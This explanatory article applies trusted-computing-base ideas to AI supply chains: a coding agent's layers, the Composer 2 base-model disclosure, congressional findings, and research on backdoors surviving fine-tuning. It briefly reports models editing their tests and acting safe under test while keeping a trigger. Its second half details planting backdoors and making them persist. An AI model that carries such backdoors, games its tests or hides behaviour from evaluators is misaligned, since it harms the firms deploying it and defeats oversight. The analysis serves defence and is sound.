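# Trusting AI systems built on foundation models that their users cannot inspect

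## What a trusted base is, and why model weights fit the idea badly

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that other developers adapt or build software around for many uses. Most AI products are built on one, and the firm that sells the product usually did not train it. One company may fine-tune the model, another compress it, another rent out the servers it runs on, and another write the software people use. None of them can read the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, the way a programmer reads code. The customer often cannot obtain the weights at all.

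Computer security has dealt with this kind of dependence for half a century. Its central idea is the trusted base (in the security literature, the trusted computing base), which is all the parts of a system that can break its security if they fail or are malicious. For an AI product, this raises the practical question of which parts between the original training and the user could compromise everything built on them, and what evidence there is that they won't.

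### Keep it small, and verify it

The standard definition of a trusted base comes from the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (Department of Defense, 1985), a US scheme for rating computers that handle sensitive information, usually called the Orange Book. It defines the base as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy, meaning the rules about who may do what. Designers must build the base so that nothing outside it needs to be trusted. On an ordinary computer, the core of the operating system, the kernel, belongs to the base. A game does not, because a working kernel stops the game from reading files that the rules put off limits. The boundary depends on the policy. If the rules concern something only an application can interpret, such as which payments need a second signature, then that application belongs to the base too.

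In security engineering, a trusted part of a system is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy part is one that won't fail. *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook, illustrates the difference with a US National Security Agency employee who is seen selling key material to a Chinese diplomat in an airport toilet. The employee is trusted but not trustworthy. A foundation model becomes trusted once a product depends on it for security, whether or not anyone has checked that it is trustworthy.

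A trusted base should be as small and simple as its job allows, because confidence in it drops as the code grows. Someone should also verify it, by analysis as well as testing.

Operating systems show the benefits of following the rules and the effort it takes. *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2020) puts the Linux kernel at about 20 million lines of code and seL4, a stripped-down kernel for critical systems, at roughly ten thousand. It also reports a study of known critical Linux compromises, which found that a minimal kernel would have eliminated 29% of them and reduced another 55% below critical severity. A small kernel also makes proof feasible, if only just. According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), the first mathematical proof that seL4's code does what its specification requires covered 8,500 lines of code and took 200,000 lines of proof and 11 person-years. The effort grows with the square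 of the specification's size. The proof still assumes that the hardware works. It doesn't have to assume that the compiler, the program that turns source code into the binary a machine runs, is correct, because the team built separate tools to prove that the binary matches the source.

### Thompson's compiler

The classic reason for taking such trouble over a compiler comes from Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. His Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), described an attack that leaves no trace in any source code.

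It relies on an oddity of compilers written in their own language. Suppose programmers want the C compiler to accept "\v" as the symbol for a vertical tab, which has the character code 11. They write the number 11 into the compiler's source, compile it and install the result. Now they can replace the 11 in the source with "\v", because the installed compiler already has the translation. From then on the number exists only in the binary, and each compiler binary hands it to the next. Thompson used the same route for something worse:

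1. He changed the compiler's source so that, whenever its input was the Unix login program, it would add code accepting one extra password of his choosing. With that password he could log in as any user.
2. He added a second change for the case in which the input is the compiler's own source. The compiler would then insert both changes into its output, using the trick by which a program can print a copy of itself.
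3. He compiled this altered source with the normal compiler and installed the resulting binary as the official one.
4. He took both changes out of the source.

Someone who now reads the source of the compiler or the login program will find nothing wrong. But if they rebuild the compiler from that clean source using the installed binary, they get another compromised compiler, which will compromise the next login program it compiles.

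Thompson implemented this attack. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, obtained the original code from him and ran it in an emulator of the old system. The code is 99 lines plus a 20-line script and dates from 1975 at the latest. Thompson had let another Unix group copy the compromised compiler to see whether they would find out. They noticed a problem only because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself.

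The login program can be no more trustworthy than the compiler that built it, and that compiler can be no more trustworthy than the one used to build it. Reading the login program reveals nothing about these compilers. Thompson added that an assembler or a processor's microcode could carry the same attack, and that it is harder to detect at lower levels. One countermeasure compares the results of two independently built compilers, but both must be given clean source code.

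### From pretraining to product

A foundation model also reaches its users through a chain of tools, starting with pretraining, in which the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a massive collection of text. The next step is usually supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to follow instructions. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), this step uses thousands to millions of labelled examples.

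In the next stage, preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answer they would prefer (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from the comparisons. Reinforcement learning can also use other rewards, such as the automatically verifiable scores listed in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026). For a coding model, the score might depend on whether the code passes its tests.

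Other firms may change the result further. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) sets out the main ways and what each depends on. An adapter, usually a LoRA, leaves the base model's weights frozen and adds a small set of new weights, which work properly only with the exact base version its developer used. Distillation trains a smaller student model to imitate the outputs of a larger teacher, so the student depends on the teacher as well as on its own starting point. Merging averages the weights of several models without further training, and the merged model inherits from all of them.

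Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, for instance 4 where the original used 16. Different tools round the weights differently. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) traces a 4-bit model from its training format through export and conversion to the bytes that a server loads, and finds that the stored values can change at each handover. A company then hosts the model, which means running it on its servers and answering requests. The harness, which is ordinary software, feeds text to the model, interprets the output and carries out any actions the output calls for, such as opening a file or running a command.

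A firm that wants its own coding agent might start with a compressed copy of an open-weight base model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. It might then add an adapter, pay a hosting service to run the combination, and connect it to a harness with shell access, so that text from the model can become commands on the firm's machines. Each step from base training to harness is a layer. Earlier layers are upstream and later ones are downstream, and this firm is far downstream.

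### Backdoors and misalignment

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted on purpose, that appears only under a particular condition. The condition is called the trigger, and what the system then does is called the payload. The Orange Book called this a "trap door", a hidden mechanism for getting round a system's protections that someone activates in a non-obvious way, such as with a special key sequence.

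Cox built a harmless backdoor into a modern compiler. When a program contains the text "hello, world", the compiler swaps in other text, and the finished program prints "backdoored!". The greeting is the trigger and the swap is the payload. Suppose someone trains the same backdoor into a language model that writes code. A tester sends 200 requests containing the greeting, and the altered text appears in 170 of the answers. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, is 85%. The compiler's rate would be 100% because it matches text exactly.

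The rate means little unless the tester also states how many attempts each input got. If a payload appears half the time on a single attempt, five independent attempts will produce it at least once about 97% of the time. A malicious attacker would also choose a rarer trigger than Cox did, so that ordinary use never sets it off.

Misalignment is a different fault: a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend. It may arise without an attacker and need no trigger. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests may have learned to edit the tests. The distinction matters less to the downstream firm than one might hope, because both faults come with the weights and neither is visible in them.

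### Where the analogy strains

In conventional systems, each trusted layer gives the next one a definite guarantee. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the usual example, in which hardware controls access to memory, the kernel uses that control to keep applications apart, and applications rely on the separation. Models are also built in layers, but a firm that trains an adapter receives weights from upstream with no comparable guarantee about how they will make the model behave.

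The firm cannot recover such a guarantee by reading source code either. Thompson's victims had clean source code that stated how the login program should check a password. A model's nearest equivalent is its training data, training program and settings. Even if a developer published all of these, they would not describe the model's behaviour, because no line in them determines what the model does with a given request. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls model files large, opaque and hard to inspect, and adds that a malicious adapter can change behaviour without altering the base weights. Compression is the step most like compiling, but a buyer would need the full build settings to repeat it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examined 198 repositories of compressed models and found none that disclosed them all. Nineteen named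 the release of the compression tool, but none named the compiler behind it or the type of processor it targeted.

Christodorescu and colleagues focus on a different problem, which is that putting a language model inside the trusted base makes the base probabilistic. They compare this to building memory protection on a hardware switch that works most of the time. An attacker can keep retrying against a guard that refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. No one can currently prove that a model will always follow a rule, as engineers can for a small kernel. Saying that a model was trained never to do something is a statistical claim about inputs resembling those in training.

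Random variation between answers is probably the smaller part of this problem. An operator can usually make a model's answers nearly repeatable by having it always pick the most likely next token, but an attacker can reliably exploit a repeatable mistake. The harder problem is that nobody knows in advance which inputs cause mistakes, while attackers can search for them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that language models work in continuous spaces, where optimization methods can efficiently find harmless-looking inputs that break the rules. A backdoor makes this worse, because a 99% success rate measured on ordinary requests gives no information about requests that contain the trigger, which the testers never tried.

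The model's size is another problem. The usual way to satisfy both classic rules is to move whatever is large and complicated out of the trusted base and verify the small remainder. In the coding agent, that remainder is the harness, which a competent team could review. The model is by far the largest part, and it has no specification to verify it against, since "write good code and do no harm" does not count as one. The Orange Book described a milder form of this problem in systems whose makers had added security late, so that the trusted base spread over most of the system. It concluded that test results were the only evidence available for these systems, and that a later attack might always succeed because no test of something so complex is exhaustive. It put these systems in its lower classes.

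Christodorescu and colleagues define the trusted base as what an attacker cannot influence, while Anderson's chapter calls a part trusted if its failure can break the security policy. In a well-built conventional system, the two definitions pick out the same parts, because engineers guard against tampering with any part that security depends on. In an agent, the model meets only the second definition. An attacker can influence it because it processes web pages and bug reports that strangers wrote, but its failure can still break the security policy because the harness acts on its output.

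Christodorescu and colleagues think that provable defences on such a base may be impossible. They suggest correcting the model with deterministic information from outside it. An earlier system, SkillFence, did this by using people's browsing history and installed apps to catch a voice assistant's misunderstandings. A firm may reasonably settle for defences that can't be proven, and it can also take some decisions away from the model. If a reference monitor, a small piece of ordinary software that every action must pass through, blocks all network connections from the agent's shell, the model is no longer in the trusted base for that rule. The model remains in the trusted base for the agent's main job, because no rule about shell commands will catch a subtly unsafe line in the code that the firm wanted the agent to write.

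## Mapping what a deployed system depends on

A firm that lets a model write its code depends on everyone who shaped that model, and often doesn't know who they are. It can find out a good deal by mapping what its own system relies on at each layer.

### Drawing the chain

The map should start from a rule the system must not break, because the trusted base differs from rule to rule. Working backwards, the firm finds the component that could carry out the forbidden action, lists everything that can influence that component, and asks what each item's maker built it from. Eventually the records run out, and the firm should enter "unknown" at that point and leave it on the map.

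For each layer, the firm records who controls it, what they could change, what a downstream developer would notice if they did, and which claim that developer is relying on. There are three claims to tell apart:

- **This is the right file.** The firm is running exactly what the named supplier published.
- **The supplier made it as described.** A compressed copy, for example, comes from the base model it names, and the supplier did nothing to it except compress it.
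- **It behaves as intended.** This has to hold for inputs that an attacker chooses as well as for ordinary ones.

Evidence for one claim may not support the others. Thompson's compromised compiler was the official binary, so a user who checked for the official file would have accepted it. Similarly, a developer's account of a training run can be honest and complete even if the run taught the model to edit its tests.

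The column on what a downstream developer would notice needs the most care. Developers notice changes in what they measure, which for a model is usually quality, speed and price. A change that affects none of these can go unnoticed for as long as the product is in use.

### The coding agent in full

Suppose the firm sells accounting software and wants an agent that reads bug reports, edits code and runs the tests. Five suppliers contribute to the agent. A large AI developer trained the base model and published its weights. A volunteer group compressed the weights from 16 bits each to 4 and uploaded the result to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. A contractor trained an adapter on the firm's past bug fixes. A hosting company runs the compressed model and the adapter on its servers. An open-source project wrote the harness, which can edit files, run shell commands and open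 web pages. The firm added its own settings and a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every request.

The firm has two rules. Its unreleased source code must not reach outsiders, and nobody may use the agent to plant a weakness in the software it ships.

| Layer | Who controls it | What they could change | What the firm would notice | Claim the firm relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
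| Base training | AI developer | Training data, rewards, every weight | Weak coding, but not behaviour that needs a rare trigger | Made as described; behaves as intended |
| Compression | Volunteer group | Any weight | A copy that won't load, or codes much worse | Right file; made as described |
| Adapter | Contractor | The added weights and, through them, any behaviour of the combined model | Poor results on the firm's own bugs | Made as described; behaves as intended |
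| Hosting | Hosting company | Which model and adapter answer; the text going in and out | Outages, delays, a large drop in quality | Right file |
| Harness | Open-source project and the firm | Tools, permissions, system prompt, logs | Most changes, if someone reads the code | Behaves as intended |

The compression row is easy to underrate. Rounding changes nearly every weight even without tampering, so the firm can't detect tampering just by checking whether the compressed weights differ from the originals.

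The rows also describe the parts separately, while the firm runs them together. If the contractor tested the adapter on the 16-bit base, each supplier could truthfully report that its part passed, even though nobody has tested the adapter on the 4-bit copy that the firm uses.

Each rule has a different trusted base. The trusted base for the secrecy rule includes the hosting company, however well the model behaves, because every file the agent reads passes through the company's servers. It also includes the contractor, because the contractor received copies of the old bug fixes. The makers of the weights matter to this rule mainly because the harness can reach the internet, and would matter much less if the firm cut that connection. The trusted base for the rule against planted weaknesses includes all five suppliers.

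The rows leave out some dependencies. Hugging Face could deliver a different file from the one the volunteers uploaded, and the volunteers' conversion software could contain a fault. The firm should also list bug reports and web pages because strangers write them, even though these aren't layers the agent is built from.

### Inside or outside the trusted base

Published designs disagree about whether the model belongs inside the trust boundary. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, put the model's weights and the system prompt inside it, along with the software that isolates and runs tools, the store of passwords and keys, and the index of private documents that the agent searches. They leave user requests, external content and tool outputs outside. Yet they also call the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs checking before it runs,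 and they tell operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

These positions are compatible if the firm treats the weights and the output separately. Someone who alters the weights can break the system, so the firm has to care who can alter them. Someone who writes a bug report can influence the output, so the harness shouldn't execute that output without checking it. Including the weights usefully puts the base developer, the volunteers and the contractor on the list of parties who could do serious harm, but it also obliges the firm to verify the weights, which it can't do.

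In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) address a different threat, a cloud operator who is hostile or whose machines an attacker has taken over. The trusted base of their system, Omega, consists of processors that shield a program's memory from the operator and the runtime software that starts agents and checks their actions against a policy. Models, adapters and prompts start outside this base. Before one of them can influence the agent, Omega measures it by computing a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The digest becomes part of a signed identity for the whole agent. From then on, Bodea and colleagues assume that the component behaves according to its measurement.

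With a system like this, the accounting firm could largely remove the hosting company from its trusted base, though it would have to trust the makers of the processors instead. It could confirm that the right model and adapter were running, but not that they behaved as intended, because a backdoored model also has a valid fingerprint. Omega's policy checks would still restrict what a backdoored model could do with its tools. But the firm would have to trust the model for the content of the code it writes, because of the assumption about measured components.

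Other designs keep the model outside the trusted base permanently by enforcing rules regardless of what the model outputs. This is the strongest position a firm can have, but it is available only for rules that ordinary software can check, such as a ban on network connections. Ordinary software can't check a rule against planted weaknesses, so a firm that places the model outside its trusted base for that rule has mapped its dependencies incorrectly.

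### Composer 2 and its undisclosed base

Anysphere sells a coding tool, Cursor, with an agent much like the accounting firm's. When it launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026, the announcement didn't mention that another company had trained the base model. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, a developer known as Fynn discovered the base model's origin by sending Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that shows the requests leaving a computer. One request contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anysphere confirmed the connection within hours, and one of its founders acknowledged that it should have disclosed the base model from the start.

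The discovery owed a lot to luck. Fynn noted that Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it in the new one too. The evidence was also only an internal model name, and the same request would have revealed nothing about the model's origin if Cursor had chosen a different name.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) now makes public much of what Composer 2 depends on. Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on mostly code, added a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and then applied reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. It updated all the weights, whereas the accounting firm's contractor added only an adapter. The finished model works through a harness that lets it edit files, run shell commands and search the web. A Cursor executive quoted by VentureBeat said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute,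 but that figure doesn't measure how much of the base model's behaviour remains.

Cursor's account also gives an idea of what a developer in the middle of a chain notices. Cursor chose its base model by testing how well candidates predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about coding and how well they kept track of state, and by considering how efficiently it could run them. These are sensible criteria for a coding product, but none of them would expose a backdoor. During reinforcement learning, Cursor saw the model begin to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal. It could adjust the rewards in response because it was watching the training, which customers who receive the finished model can't see.

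Even when a system's base model is known, other things it depends on can remain unknown. According to the deeplearning.ai article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 was built the same way as its predecessor, again starting from Kimi, but Cursor hasn't disclosed the additional training data.

### What three companies told Congress

In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party examined three companies, including Anysphere. The committees' Republican chairmen argue that American firms are becoming dangerously dependent on Chinese models. Even readers who doubt the chairmen's policy can learn from the company records what such dependence looks like inside a business.

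DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It estimated that replacing one model, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The number of models a company uses is therefore a poor guide to how hard they would be to replace, and a map should record how deeply each one is embedded in the product.

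Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The committees accepted that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. But this changes only the hosting row of the table, not the base training row, so it does not change how the models behave.

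Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one, so an auditor who looked for model suppliers in their invoices would have missed the Chinese models they used. The chairmen point out that anyone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin. The tracing problem would be the same for models from any country. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the chairmen's 12 recommendations, which include an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components behind a product.

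### Family trees with missing records

Download counts give a rough idea of which base models matter. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 leading open language models and attributed 1.15 billion of 2.04 billion cumulative downloads (56%) to Chinese ones by March 2026. *China Focus* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites Hugging Face data giving Chinese models a 41% share over the past year. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found a share of only 17.1% for the year to August 2025, though this was still higher than the United States' share. It covered all kinds of models, including image generators, and counted at most one download of a model per user per day. All these figures are weak evidence of use, because automated software inflates them by fetching the same files repeatedly, while a company that downloads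 a model once and serves it to millions of people may add a single download.

Counts of derivatives, the models that people build from other models, are more informative about shared dependence. Lambert and Brand found that only 1% of new derivatives were built on Qwen in January 2024, but 69% were by February 2026. These Qwen derivatives all depend on the same developer, though they don't all start from the same weights, because Qwen is a family of many models.

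The volunteers in the coding agent's chain have real counterparts in organisations such as lmstudio-community and mlx-community, which repackage other people's models to run more efficiently, often by compressing them. Longpre and colleagues attribute more than 22% of recent downloads to such organisations.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM base model had 146 descendants across a tree of five generations. About two-thirds of all models had a model card, the page where a developer describes the model, and a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives had cards with wording that suggests automatically generated text. In about 15% of parent-child pairs, the two models had different licences. The changes tended towards looser terms,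 at times apparently in breach of the parent's licence. Safety warnings could also be lost between generations, just as licence conditions can.

These trees show only the parents that uploaders chose to declare. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) audited 1.92 million Hugging Face models and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% declared their training datasets. Some developers train from scratch and have no parent to declare, but an outsider can't tell their models from ones with an undeclared parent by looking at the entry. A commercial product like Composer 2 may never appear on the site.

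The best-known models aren't getting more open about their data either. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and about 39% in 2025. For most downloads now, anyone filling in the map's first row has to rely on what the developer says.

### Two illustrative sums

Suppose each of the coding agent's five suppliers is sound with probability 0.99, and that their faults are independent. The probability that all five are sound is then 0.99^5, or about 0.95, which leaves roughly a one-in-twenty chance that at least one is faulty.

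The assumption that faults are independent is doubtful, since two suppliers may use the same faulty conversion tool, but it hardly affects the answer. The chain would be sound with probability 0.95 if faults never coincided and 0.99 if they always did. The 0.99 assumed for each supplier is weaker, because nobody has measured it. An attacker will also look for the easiest supplier to compromise. If the volunteers' account has a poor password and their figure is really 0.90, the probability for the whole chain falls to about 0.86. The calculation also leaves out faults that arise only when sound parts are combined, such as when an adapter runs on a base that its maker never tested.

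Suppose ten products share one base model, which has a 1% chance of a fault that breaks every product built on it. There is then a 1% chance that all ten fail together. If each product had its own base with an independent 1% chance of such a fault, the chance of all ten failing would be 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion.

Using separate bases nearly eliminates the chance that every product fails at once. The average number of failures stays at 0.1, and the chance that at least one product fails rises from 1% to about 9.6%. Avoiding simultaneous failures matters little to a customer who uses one product, but a good deal to a government or company that relies on several. It also matters to a firm that has a second model review the first one's code, because a reviewer built on the same base may miss the mistakes the first model makes.

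Real base models are unlikely to be independent. Developers train on much of the same public text, and some train on the outputs of each other's models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal findings that major Chinese developers harvested outputs from American models to reproduce their abilities, so two bases from different countries may have learned from the same model. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault common to all ten bases, the probability of ten failures would be about one in a thousand, rather than the tiny figure above. The shared-base figure could be too high, because later training may have removed the base's fault from some of the ten products built on it.

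## Judging whether a backdoor upstream survives later training

Experiments so far don't justify relying on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor hidden in a downloaded model. Ordinary training on clean data often weakens a backdoor and sometimes removes it, but the result depends heavily on how the backdoor got in and whether the new training happens to cover the behaviour it triggers. A firm that fine-tunes the model can't measure whether a backdoor survived, because it doesn't know the trigger. Every survival rate in this section comes from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves and could test it with the right trigger.

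The best-known early evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family, then gave the models safety training. One backdoor made a model write code with security holes. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human preferences and even adversarial training, which targets unsafe behaviour directly. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safe in tests while keeping the backdoor.

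Hubinger and colleagues fully controlled the models they compromised, and the later training was meant to make an assistant safe. Their work therefore does not show whether an outsider who can only put text on the web could do the same, or whether a backdoor would survive the training that turns a model into a working agent. Two studies from October 2026 address these questions.

### Poison in the pretraining data

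Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They poisoned 0.1% of that text, which is 100 million tokens, or roughly half a million short documents. The poisoned documents associated a trigger with a command that downloads a script from an attacker's server and runs it. The command never changes, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time to do whatever the agent's permissions allow.

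All training after pretraining was clean. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, many of them command-line tasks, then direct preference optimization on 9,369 pairs of answers, then reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that software could score. This produced a small agent that turns requests into shell commands.

Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. The ordinary-string trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily appear in a request from someone working at the AI company of that name, so an attacker would not have to put anything in front of the agent. The rare-string trigger was a run of ten unusual characters, which an attacker would have to slip into something the agent reads, such as a web page. For each trigger, they wrote about 1,000 test requests on topics the poison had not covered. They collected 32 answers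 to each request and counted the attack as successful on that request if at least one answer contained the malicious command.

After all the clean training, the ordinary-string trigger succeeded on 13.1% of requests in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The rare-string trigger succeeded much less often, on 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% of requests. These tests used file paths the models had not seen before. Paths copied from the poisoned data worked no better, so the models had learned the general pattern.

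These figures average three training runs per size, and the runs differed widely. With the ordinary-string trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. How the documents expressed the association mattered even more. At the same dose, a second style of poison reached only 3.2% in the largest model with the ordinary-string trigger and 0% with the rare one. The survival rate therefore can't be estimated from the amount of poison without also knowing what the documents were like.

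The controls are strong evidence that the poison caused the behavior. Models trained without it never produced the malicious command, even when the trigger was present. The poisoned models never produced the command when tested after post-training on a separate set of 300 ordinary command-line requests. They produced it in at most 0.06% of answers when Hu and colleagues removed the rare trigger string from the test requests.

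The poison also did not visibly damage the models' abilities. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. At the end of the pipeline, they matched the reference command exactly on 11.5% of test requests, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. A firm choosing between them on quality would have no reason to avoid a poisoned one.

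### One attempt or thirty-two

A success rate within 32 attempts can look alarming or reassuring depending on what a reader compares it with. The calculation is the same as for the guard that fails 1% of the time. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A backdoor that works once in a thousand attempts has about a 3% chance of working at least once in 32 attempts, and about a 63% chance in 1,000 attempts.

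Hu and colleagues also published single-attempt rates, which make it possible to check the formula against their measurements:

| Model and trigger | One attempt | Formula for 32 attempts | Measured within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, ordinary string | 50.9% | Over 99.9% | 92.7% |
| 1.7 billion, ordinary string | 10.9% | 97.5% | 51.9% |
| 0.6 billion, ordinary string | 0.7% | About 20% | 13.1% |
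| 4 billion, rare string | 1.8% | 44% | 10.5% |

The formula's predictions are too high in every row because it assumes that all requests are equally susceptible. Suppose instead that the rare string worked 18% of the time on a tenth of the requests and never on the rest. The average would still be 1.8%, but after 32 attempts only about 10% of requests would have produced a success, nearly all of the susceptible ones. This is only an illustration, and differences between the three training runs also contribute to the overestimate, but the result is close to the measured figure.

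Repeating one request is therefore a poor strategy for an attacker. Trying 32 different requests once each is better, because each one might be susceptible. If the requests are independent and the average rate is 1.8%, the formula's 44% is the right estimate. An attacker who can add the trigger to many bug reports can do roughly this.

### Backdoors in finished models

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied a malicious supplier rather than poisoned web text. They trained a backdoor into three finished Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When a particular comment appeared in the code or the task description, the model issued a command that uploaded a file of credentials to an attacker. They then acted as an unsuspecting developer and trained the models to fix software bugs.

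Before fine-tuning, the backdoor worked on all 100 test inputs with the trigger. Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 clean examples of successful bug fixes cut its success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in the three models, from smallest to largest. Reinforcement learning on 1,600 further tasks left the rate almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. The payload never appeared on the 100 matching inputs without the trigger.

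The model got one attempt at each of these inputs and always chose its most likely next token. The 20% is therefore not directly comparable to the 92.7% that Hu and colleagues measured within 32 attempts, and the gap doesn't show that poisoned pretraining is nearly five times as dangerous. Their single-attempt figure of 50.9% is a closer comparison, though they sampled answers at random and used a different task and payload. Even a 7% success rate is not negligible. If an attacker could get the trigger into ten different inputs, and each had an independent 7% chance of working, at least one would succeed about 52% of the time. At 20%, the figure would be 89%.

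The rates also depend on details that a developer wouldn't think of as security decisions. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate was 20% when the trigger came at a random point in a session, but 2% when it came at the earliest possible point. In an earlier version of the experiment, which divided the data differently, the rates after fine-tuning were 40% for that model and 49% for the smallest one. Zhan and colleagues saw some rates rise during reinforcement learning, in one case from 6% to 12%, but they don't know why or whether it would happen again.

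Other studies found similarly mixed results:

- Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, worked with agents that use tools and browse the web. Reinforcement learning that rewarded finished tasks made their agents better at the tasks without removing the backdoor.
- Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, used the length of the input as a trigger, with a payload that revealed the system prompt. After they fine-tuned the model to classify news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified articles as accurately as one trained from a clean start.
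- Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, saw one conventional backdoor in a 1-billion-parameter model fall from 87% to 4% after clean fine-tuning. In a model half that size, the same kind of backdoor fell only from 100% to 70%.

All these rates are for backdoors that nobody had tried to protect against later training. A supplier can deliberately raise the survival rate. Zhan and colleagues increased it from 20% to 76% after both training stages in the 7-billion-parameter model, and Cui and colleagues kept 99% to 100% of their backdoors in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The lower rates are therefore a reasonable guide to what a careless attacker would achieve, but not an upper limit for a determined one.

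### What one training step does to a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why clean training erodes some backdoors more than others. They measure a backdoor's strength by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the payload when the trigger is present. A lower loss means a stronger backdoor. The loss is about 0.1 when the payload has a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1.

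A gradient lists how fast a loss would rise as each weight increased. In one step of fine-tuning, the developer computes the gradient of the loss on clean examples, G_clean, and moves every weight a small distance in the opposite direction. The distance depends on a step size, η. If G_backdoor is the gradient of the backdoor's own loss, then to a first approximation:

change in backdoor loss ≈ −η × (G_backdoor · G_clean)

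The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the sum is negative, the training step raises the loss on the backdoor and so weakens the backdoor. If the sum is positive, the step strengthens the backdoor while improving the model at its ordinary task. If the sum is close to zero, the step barely changes the backdoor.

In a model with only two weights, the backdoor gradient might be (2, −1) and the clean gradient (1, 3). Their inner product is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 3 = −1, so a clean training step of size 0.1 raises the backdoor's loss by 0.1, which multiplies the payload's probability by about 0.9. Many such steps could make the payload rare. But if the clean gradient were (1, 2), the inner product would be zero, and the step would not affect the backdoor.

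The developer's examples don't contain the trigger, so they weaken the backdoor only as a side effect of the two behaviours sharing weights. In all three of the original backdoored models, Zhan and colleagues found that the gradients for the two behaviours conflicted, which fits the large drop in the backdoor's strength during fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter model had the weakest conflict and the strongest initial backdoor, and it kept the most of its backdoor. Three models are weak evidence, but a larger comparison among altered versions of a single model gave a similar result.

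The formula also suggests why more of the same training may not help. As a model comes to fit its examples, the clean gradient tends to shrink, and so does the pressure on the backdoor. When Zhan and colleagues roughly doubled the fine-tuning on the original data, the rate in the 7-billion-parameter model fell only from 20% to 17%. A similar amount of further training on examples the model had never seen brought it down to 2%. Those examples also came from failed attempts at fixing bugs, so their novelty may not fully explain the drop. Even training meant to remove an unknown backdoor gives uneven results. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) found that the first step of one such procedure erased only about 56% of backdoors.

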